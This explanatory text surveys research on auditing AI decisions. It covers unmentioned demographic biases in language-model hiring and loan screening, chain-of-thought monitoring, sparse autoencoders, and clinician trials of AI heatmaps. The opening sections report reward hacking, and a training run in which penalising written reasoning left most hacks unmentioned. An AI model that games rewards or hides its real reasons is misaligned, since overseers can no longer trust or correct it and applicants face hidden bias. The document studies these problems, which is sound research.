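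Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons by keyword and had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or gender in the conditions with significant gaps. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. Its decision on 63 CVs flipped when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning didn't mention that signal in any of those cases. Some of the flips may have been chance variation between runs. Still, zero mentions in 63 cases would be unlikely if Claude mentioned race or gender in more than about 5% of such cases.

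Stated reasoning has proved more useful for catching models that cheat on programming tasks. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Having GPT-4o read another model's reasoning caught the hacking much more reliably than monitoring that model's actions and outputs alone. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the results differ because a hard task may force a model to work out its plan in writing, whereas it can easily produce a respectable reason for rejecting a CV, whatever the actual cause. If they are right, auditors can rely on stated reasoning least in routine screening decisions, where discrimination is a serious concern.

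### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A developer who finds objectionable reasoning might want to train the model not to write it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), includes evidence on what can happen. The evidence comes from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

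During training with a penalty that covered the model's reasoning, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

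Someone who counted only the mentions would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and didn't involve discrimination, but a lender that penalised its model for writing about religion could face the same risk. The model might mention religion less often without any change in who gets a loan.

### Two versions of the same loan application

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) compare what models write with what changes their decisions. They look for "unverbalized biases", factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a reason. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

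Their procedure uses a language model to suggest attributes that might influence a decision, so a person doesn't have to. Software sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts, and the language model reads three from each, 30 in total. It doesn't see any decisions by the model under test. For each attribute it suggests, it also writes instructions for making the attribute more prominent and for removing it. Following these instructions produces two versions of every application. Another language model checks whether the edits changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the suggested attributes.

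The model under test then decides on both versions. Pairs with the same decision carry no evidence of an effect, so the analysis uses only the pairs where the decision flipped. If the attribute doesn't matter, flips should be about equally common in both directions. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that balance:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of applications the model approves only in the first version, and c is the number it approves only in the second. A large χ² means that chance is unlikely to explain the imbalance.

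In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 2,500 loan applications, each in versions that differed in the applicant's religion. It approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often (p = 9.15 × 10⁻⁷). These figures imply that about 224 decisions flipped in favour of the minority religion and 131 against it. Many individual flips were therefore probably noise, and the evidence of bias is the difference between the two counts. In one published pair, Claude did not cite religion in either response. It rejected one version because of the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because it judged that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

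Testing many attributes produces false alarms. If 50 irrelevant attributes each had a 5% chance of looking significant, two or three would on average. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of attributes, so each of 50 attributes must reach p < 0.001. They also test in stages, starting with 20 applications per cluster and doubling the number each time. An attribute can pass early only if the evidence is very strong, and they drop it if its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Testing in stages reduces the number of requests by about a third.

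Another language model checks whether the reasoning for the flipped pairs cites the attribute as a justification. Repeating a detail from the application doesn't count, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. The procedure drops any attribute with a citation rate above 30%. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped, which is low enough for the procedure to count it as unmentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the exact threshold mattered little because most attributes had rates well above or well below 30%.

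### What seven models left unmentioned

The study covered two sizes of Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers have since released newer models. The table shows the number of models for which Arcuschin and colleagues found an unmentioned factor.

| Task | Applications | Favoured women | Favoured ethnic minorities | Other factors favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
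| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | English proficiency (3), formal writing (2), minority religion (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | None |

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Favouring women for a loan is hard to defend, but a lender might justify considering how formally an applicant writes. The procedure doesn't determine whether a factor is justified, and some of the factors it finds may be legitimate criteria that the model didn't write down.

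The models mentioned many of the factors that influenced them. In hiring, for example, they discussed how close candidates lived and their international experience. On the loan task, the mention filter removed 97.0% of the proposed attributes for QwQ-32B, which has special training in reasoning, and 97.2% for a related model without that training. Reasoning training evidently didn't make QwQ-32B more open about its decisions. The filter can remove an attribute before the statistical test is complete, so these percentages may include attributes with no proven effect.

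Grok 4.1 Fast looked the most transparent, mentioning one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it wrote that a demographic detail was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The filter tends to count this as a mention and drop the attribute, even if the detail still affects the decision. If a model discussed race in every response and always favoured one group, this procedure could miss the bias, but group approval rates would still show it.

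Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure on biases they had planted, much as researchers plant hospital tags in X-rays. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise an attribute, either secretly or openly. The procedure detected 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. When they repeated the loan test five times on the smaller Gemma, the procedure flagged gender every time and English proficiency four times.

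I would put more weight on the overall pattern than on any single small effect.

A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, which is odd for results that passed a corrected significance test. But across six of the models, all 22 gender results favoured women and all 21 results on race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Some of these 43 results come from testing the same attribute in different words, so they aren't all independent.

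The edits can also introduce problems. In the published loan example, the applicant has the Hispanic name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation, and this unusual combination might affect a model differently than religion alone would. A more basic limit is that the procedure tests only the attributes that a language model generates from 30 applications.

### Sparse autoencoders

Looking inside the model might reveal factors that neither a person nor a language model would propose. One layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, computes 2,304 numbers, called activations, for each token. A single activation often responds to several unrelated concepts, so reading them one by one reveals little. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular combination of activations. This works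 as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature values z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the W and b values to minimise

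‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest feature values and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a loan model has only two activations, and an autoencoder has three features with these directions:

- debt: (1, 0)
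- formal writing: (0, 1)
- religion: (0.6, 0.8)

If the activations are (1.2, 1.6), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly as 2 × religion, or as 1.2 × debt plus 1.6 × formal writing. The feature values add up to 2 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so the penalty favours religion. That explanation is right if the application mentions religion, but if it is a formal letter about debt, the auditor gets the wrong explanation even though the reconstruction is perfect.

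The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts in which it has the highest values and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They can check the name by giving it to another language model and asking it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. In early work on a small language model, the names included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

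An auditor could run thousands of loan applications through the model and list the features whose values differ between approved and rejected applicants. A "religion" feature on that list would suggest bias but not prove it, because a model can represent religion without using it to decide. The auditor would still have to change the feature, or the application, and see whether the decision changes.

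### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have done poorly in some large evaluations. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) discusses two of them. One covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on autoencoder features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the activations. The other covered 500 concepts, and several simpler methods detected them better than the autoencoder did. Prompting a model to write about a chosen concept also worked better than changing a feature.

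Peng and colleagues argue that these failures all involve concepts that somebody had named beforehand. An autoencoder's features come from an imperfect copy of the activations, so they can't contain more information about religion than the activations do. If an auditor already suspects religion, she should train a classifier for it directly. She can't do that for a factor she hasn't thought of, but an autoencoder gives her a list of candidates. A familiar concept still counts as unknown here if she can't say in advance that it is the answer.

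Peng and colleagues describe two successful uses of autoencoders. Researchers used them to find concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers, and to find out what language models represent while writing a poem or adding numbers. Peng and colleagues also propose further uses, including auditing models for unknown biases.

The distinction explains the mixed results well, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are the best way to discover unknown biases. The procedure from Arcuschin and colleagues also lists candidate biases, and it found biases related to Spanish ability and formal writing without access to the models' activations. A fair test would give both methods the same model with planted biases and count how many each finds.

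An autoencoder's list may also be badly incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Each type accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. This is worrying for an auditor, because a minority religion may appear in very few texts. In an easier version where all directions were equally common, one type recovered 99.9%, so the failure isn't inevitable.

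Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately weakened ones on activations from real language models. One weakened version, whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points, scored 0.88 on a test of how well names fit the features, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. It did as well as the ordinary autoencoder or better on a test of editing one fact without disturbing others, such as changing which country Paris is in but not its language.

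Learned features still performed better than random ones. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which left each direction considerable room to turn towards something useful. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from at least 0.72 to about 0.6. More troubling, when the encoder's weights stayed random, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 on naming, where guessing would give 0.5. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat a convincing name as evidence that a feature matters to the model. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the technique itself.

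Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features if they start from different random weights. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model ignores religion just because one autoencoder has no feature for it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) combines several autoencoders. It either trains each one separately or trains each new one on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. The combinations were better than a single autoencoder at detecting concepts and removing spurious correlations.

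### Removing race and gender from a hiring model

Once an auditor knows which attribute to look for, she can find its direction without an autoencoder. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction for race. They did the same for gender. While the model read a CV, they edited its activations v at every layer:

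v′ = v − (v · u − m)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the edit sets every CV's value along u to 3 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. The method requires access to the model's activations, so an employer that uses a commercial model through the developer's website can't apply it.

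The edit also helped to explain why models favoured candidates from some colleges. Karvonen and Marks removed the candidates' names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit came from separate texts that signalled race in other ways, yet it removed most of this gap. The models had therefore probably inferred race from the college, rather than responding mainly to its prestige or location.

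### How the test affects the result

Adding a company description raised the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11, so an auditor who used only the plain prompt would have passed the model. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined other features of audits with five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some minorities when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent the models 40,726 requests with applications under different names, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

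The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black candidates received ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study. The hiring tests were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the earlier one, but the lending and triage tests were not.

These results don't establish that newer models are fairer, because the prompts were minimal and older models also showed little bias with such prompts. The researchers also turned off reasoning where they could, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason before they decide.

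When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications that were identical except for names that signalled race, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so a tie doesn't show that race in particular has no effect on a model's ranking. When asked afterwards what the requests were for, the models described both kinds as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications and balance the names across them.

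In those rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this was nearly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the same group first could mistake this advantage for discrimination.

The researchers nearly made a similar mistake. Rewording the instructions seemed to shift the racial gap by 0.32, but in that part of the data, Black and white names had appeared on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift shrank to 0.01. Neither question format nor wording made a detectable difference, so the paper's title overstates the evidence on both. The company description had a much clearer effect, so an auditor should test a model with the full prompt that the employer uses.

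## Heatmaps and similar cases as aids to diagnosis

An auditor can test a language model on thousands of altered job applications before an employer uses it, but a doctor may have only a few minutes to decide whether to follow a prediction about one patient. An explanation helps the doctor only if she makes better decisions with it than with the prediction alone.

With medical images, the explanation is usually a heatmap. The main alternative is a prototype explanation, which shows the patient's image next to a typical case from the training data. Researchers have tested both on practising clinicians, nearly always with stored images of past patients.

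### A sound model and a biased one

The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software in healthcare, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, in the hope that they will notice when the model is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports an experiment that tested whether they do, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

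The clinicians, who worked in 13 US states, read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI's rating for each disease. The ratings came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps as well, and the other 231 didn't see them.

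Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI ratings | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

A biased rating lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as a standard one raised it. By these estimates, an AI without heatmaps lowers accuracy overall once about a fifth of its ratings are biased in this way.

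With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or even done some harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would make up for less than two-thirds of the damage. The apparent benefit was similarly small with the standard model, at 1.5 points. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to catch the bias, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased model.

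### Seeing the flaw and acting on it

For one patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covered part of the lung that doctors consider relevant. For a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's heatmap highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. The researchers had trained this model to predict age and presented its output as a rating for pneumonia. Although the flaw was visible in the heatmap, some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

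To benefit from that heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright areas lie outside the lungs and take them as evidence of what the model uses, rather than as imprecise highlighting. She also has to realize that bones can reveal age and decide that age shouldn't settle the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour, the experiment's first author, said that a clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". Bright bones alone are weak evidence that a model is flawed, because sound models can also produce odd heatmaps, as they did for the hand X-rays that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

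Even if she gets through all these steps, she can only ignore the AI and rely on her own judgement, which takes her back to about 73%. An engineer who saw the same heatmap before release could stop the model from reaching any patient.

The experiment doesn't show which step failed. Its setting was also artificial, because the clinicians couldn't examine patients or order another test, and each saw only three biased ratings. But *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists, in which heatmaps didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

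### The most faithful heatmap of sixteen

Perhaps better heatmaps would help. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues chose their heatmap technique with unusual care. They compared 16 techniques and picked SmoothGrad because it reflected their model's decisions most accurately.

Thirty-five Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them residents, had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma (a brain tumour), from lower-grade gliomas on MRI scans. For each of 25 scans, they gave their own judgement, answered again after seeing the AI's prediction, and gave a final answer after also seeing the heatmap. This design measures the heatmap's contribution separately from the prediction's.

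| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons alone | 82.5% |
| With the prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |
| AI alone | 88.0% |

The prediction clearly improved the doctors' accuracy (p = 0.002). The heatmap added 0.8 percentage points, or one more correct answer for every five doctors who read all 25 scans, and this gain may be due to chance (p = 0.35). The order of the steps may have reduced the heatmap's effect, since the doctors had already committed to an answer twice before they saw it.

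According to Jin and colleagues, the neurosurgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, so their decisions converged on its decisions and their accuracy ended up almost the same as the AI's. When doctors and an AI make different mistakes, a doctor who could tell which of them was wrong would do better than either, but the neurosurgeons didn't achieve this.

Jin and colleagues attribute the heatmap's failure to its lack of explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features. Doctors examine the tumour to make either diagnosis, so a heatmap that highlights it is compatible with both. It shows that the model used the part of the image a doctor would already examine.

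The neurosurgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each heatmap agreed with their clinical judgement. In the four examples Jin and colleagues published, the heatmaps for two correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1 on average, and those for two incorrect predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. The last case is doubtful because the researchers question the scan's official diagnosis. The examples illustrate the danger of judging a prediction by how sensible its heatmap looks, though four are too few to show how often heatmaps mislead.

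### Marked regions and similar X-rays

The blurriness of heatmaps may be part of the problem, and a comparison with a known case might suit doctors better. Researchers led from Johns Hopkins University tested idealised versions of both ideas in 2022. Their 220 participants, mostly doctors in training, were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", described to them as an AI that performed about as well as experts. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

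Some participants saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. In reality, three radiologists had drawn the boxes and picked the examples. Because there was no model, the experiment can't measure faithfulness. It tests how well the two formats work when an expert prepares them, and a box drawn by a radiologist to support a wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than a real heatmap.

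| Accuracy of physicians | Marked regions | Similar X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average when 75% of advice is right | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The last row weights the other two by how often each kind of advice occurred. For marked regions, that is

0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5

The difference is significant with right advice (p < 0.001) but not with wrong advice (p = 0.39). Only 429 decisions involved wrong advice, and a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 11 points worse with marked regions to 6 points better. Whether the advice was right mattered far more than the format. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 69 points in one group and 59 in the other.

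Marked regions had a large advantage over similar X-rays from other patients for findings that are easy to miss. When the advice correctly named a rib fracture, 64% of physicians shown a box made the diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown a similar X-ray. For a hiatus hernia, where part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. This makes sense because a box shows the physician where to check for the finding, which another patient's X-ray can't do.

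The benefit also depended on how confident the AI appeared to be. The researchers randomly assigned each piece of advice a confidence level between 65% and 94%, and made the boxes more precise and the similar X-rays more typical at higher levels. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with similar X-rays only at high confidence, while radiologists did so only at low confidence. The researchers suspect that non-radiologists found boxes with high confidence scores especially convincing, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of similar X-rays with low scores.

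The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't tell from the table whether the marked regions helped or the similar X-rays hindered.

### Higher accuracy from less checking

Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice when it came with marked regions and about 23 when it came with a similar X-ray. The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, or "reliance without verification", which is higher the faster a physician's diagnosis falls in line with the advice. Marked regions increased simple trust both when the advice was right (p < 0.001) and when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The physicians seem not to have noticed this effect, as their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnoses didn't differ significantly between the formats.

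Quick agreement can raise accuracy without any improvement in judgement. Start with the physicians who saw similar X-rays, and suppose that in one decision out of five they stop checking and simply accept the advice:

right advice: 0.8 × 85.3 + 0.2 × 100 = 88.2%

wrong advice: 0.8 × 26.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 20.9%

average: 0.75 × 88.2 + 0.25 × 20.9 = 71.4%

Their average accuracy rises from 70.5% to 71.4%, even though they catch fewer errors. Blindly accepting the AI's advice gains 14.7 points when the advice is right and loses 26.1 when it is wrong, so it raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than 64% of the time. If the AI were right only half of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 55.7% to 54.6%.

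A physician who accepted all of the AI's answers would score 75%. The group shown marked regions scored 75.5%, and the group shown similar X-rays scored below 75%.

The marked regions may have done more than discourage thought. Blind acceptance could explain at most 4.5 of the 5 points between the groups, and it would have reduced accuracy with wrong advice to zero, but that accuracy fell only slightly, if at all. The rib fracture results suggest that the boxes also gave real help. A hospital couldn't tell these two effects apart from the averages of 75.5% and 70.5% alone. It would need separate results for right and wrong advice, with many more than two cases of wrong advice per physician.

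### Similar cases chosen by the model

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested similar cases that came from an actual model. The task was to estimate fetal age from an ultrasound image of the head. The model compares parts of the image with parts of training images and computes its estimate, a range of about two weeks, from the similarities. Because the model is interpretable, the comparisons shown on the screen are ones it uses in its calculation. The researchers had simplified the model so that the four comparisons shown covered 80% of that calculation on average, up from 42%.

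Nine sonographers and one junior obstetrician estimated gestational age from 65 images in three stages at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and the comparisons. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate (p = 0.008). Adding the comparisons reduced it to 14.3, but this further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its estimates.

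The average change was small, but the effect varied widely between clinicians. With the comparisons, six clinicians became more accurate and four became less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues give details for five of them. Agreement here means that the clinician's estimate fell within the model's range.

| Clinician | Agreement without comparisons | Agreement with comparisons | Change in error (days) | Comment on the comparisons |
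|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 | "improved my level of trust and understanding" |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 | "on occasions, it was completely off" |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 | "Helped in estimation" |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 | Proof that the model is accurate would be explanation enough |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 | "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" |

Clinician 0 began agreeing with a more accurate model almost every time and improved, while Clinician 8 agreed with it less and got worse. Their changed reliance on the model would produce both results whether or not either clinician learned anything from the comparisons. Clinician 1 is the exception, improving as much as Clinician 0 while agreeing with the model hardly more than before.

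Numerical estimates have no obvious point at which they count as wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. They count reliance as appropriate if she moves towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than hers, and doesn't when it was further away. By this measure, 65.8% of decisions were appropriate without the comparisons and 69.2% with them, a difference that may be due to chance (p = 0.3). In the final stage, clinicians ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one, so they needed to rely on the model more.

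Some of the comments suggest why the comparisons didn't persuade them. One clinician couldn't understand why examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy. This probably happened because the researchers had designed the model to let each training image count towards several age ranges. Another clinician wrote that the highlighted areas "often bore no relationship to the test image". The explanations accurately described the model's computation, but the clinicians couldn't easily use them. Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head, and none of the ten had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

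Clinicians who said the comparisons helped them tended to be the ones who improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use this study to decide which staff should see the comparisons.

With ten people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparisons always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Since nobody repeated the second stage without comparisons, some of the changes in individual results may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

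### Agreement with wrong predictions

The sonographers mostly erred by ignoring a good model, but ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, seem to have had the opposite problem. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed them data on emergency patients with COVID-19, including age, symptoms, laboratory values and findings that software had extracted from chest X-rays. An AI predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each case came with three explanations: a list of features with their SHAP values, a set of if-then rules, and the output of a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that links factors by probabilities.

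Each clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones. Across all 100 judgements, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). Similarly, in the Johns Hopkins experiment, physicians who got wrong advice reached a wrong diagnosis about three-quarters of the time.

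This doesn't show that the explanations were to blame, because none of the participants in Pavia saw predictions without them. Nobody recorded a judgement before seeing the prediction either, so some clinicians may have agreed with the AI from the start. A "wrong" prediction was one that differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and interviews with two of the clinicians suggested that many of these patients were borderline cases. Five correct predictions in a row may also have made the AI look more reliable than it was.

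Bergomi and colleagues found that clinicians with more years of experience tended to agree with the AI's predictions more often. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed with 70 to 80% of predictions, less often than the others. Neither pattern is strong evidence in a group of ten, but the first is a reason not to assume that senior doctors will catch the AI's errors.

### A heatmap in two emergency departments

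Experiments with stored images can't show whether busy doctors use heatmaps at all. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) surveyed doctors who were treating patients at two emergency departments in Southern California during the first wave of the pandemic. Software coloured chest X-rays by how likely each pixel was to show pneumonia. Over a month, 24 senior physicians and 21 residents filled in 202 short surveys about particular X-rays.

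Most physicians found the heatmap easy to use. In 41 surveys (20%), the physician said it had contributed to a medical decision. When asked how, physicians named the treatment plan 12 times, further tests 11 times and the final diagnosis 6 times (3% of all surveys). Several said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the heatmap and that the test had come back positive. Ud Din and colleagues cite this deployment as a case in which physicians did not change their diagnoses, but the survey cannot establish that.

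Carlile and colleagues didn't measure whether any decision was right, and they had no comparison group. Physicians could also decline to answer, so enthusiasts or critics may be overrepresented. The heatmap was the model's output, so there was no separate prediction for it to explain. The developers could have displayed a single probability for the whole image, but chose the heatmap so that physicians would weigh it against everything else they knew about the patient. The survey is useful evidence that a heatmap can fit into emergency work, where it mostly affected what physicians did next and seldom the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that patients were better off.

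### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

Nicolson and colleagues' model was much more accurate than the clinicians it advised, and Microsoft has also reported a large gap between AI and doctors in general diagnosis. In June 2025, King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The 21 generalist doctors in the comparison solved 19.9%, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out.

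The doctors would presumably have done better with those aids. Suppose a generalist who had them would solve 40% of such cases on her own, about twice the rate in the test. The 40% is assumed for the arithmetic, not measured.

She then gets the AI's advice on 100 of these cases, and it is right in 85. If she always accepts it, she is right in 85 too. To do better, she has to correct more of the AI's 15 errors than she adds by overruling it when it is right:

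number correct = 85 × (1 − q) + 15 × k

Here q is the share of the AI's right answers that she overrules, and k is the share of its wrong answers that she replaces with the right diagnosis. If she overrules one right answer in ten, she loses 8.5 cases and has to fix more than half of the AI's errors to break even. That would be hard for someone who would solve 40% of the cases on her own.

A perfect explanation would flag every AI error and no correct answers. If she then solved 40% of the 15 cases that the AI got wrong, she would reach 91 out of 100, six more than the AI alone. Even 91 is probably too high, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for her too. She could gain more only if the explanation also helped her find the right diagnosis.

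By contrast, persuading her to accept everything would raise her score from 40 to 85. Because most of the possible improvement comes from acceptance, the most convincing explanation would do best in an experiment that measured only average accuracy, even if it was no more faithful than the randomly highlighted words in the hotel review experiment.

The AI's lead also holds only for cases like those in the test, and a model can do much worse at a new hospital, as the COVID-19 classifiers did. A doctor who has seen her AI be right for most of hundreds of patients has good reason to follow it, but she may keep following it after a new scanner or a different group of patients has made it unreliable. The Michigan clinicians had heatmaps to help them catch this kind of failure and still lost about nine points. Nicolson and colleagues cite researchers who prefer to pursue safety through rigorous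 testing of the model, at the hospital that developed it and elsewhere, rather than through explanations. Such testing can detect a drop in accuracy without relying on doctors to notice it from a heatmap.

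## Feature lists and written reasoning as aids to clinical decisions

Jin and colleagues blamed the failure of their brain tumour heatmaps on the lack of explicit reasons. Other formats supply reasons. When a model works from patients' records instead of images, its risk score or recommended dose often comes with a list of the measurements that contributed most. Language models can also write out why a diagnosis seems likely.

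### Doses for patients with sepsis

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure can collapse. Doctors treat the low pressure with fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they differ widely in how much of each they give. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose both doses for patients described on a computer screen. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the doses recommended by a system called the AI Clinician, or those recommended doses with a list of five features to explain them.

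The table shows how much doses for the same patients differed, in either direction, from those chosen by doctors who saw only the data.

| Added to the patient's data | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (may be chance) | 0.04 (may be chance) |
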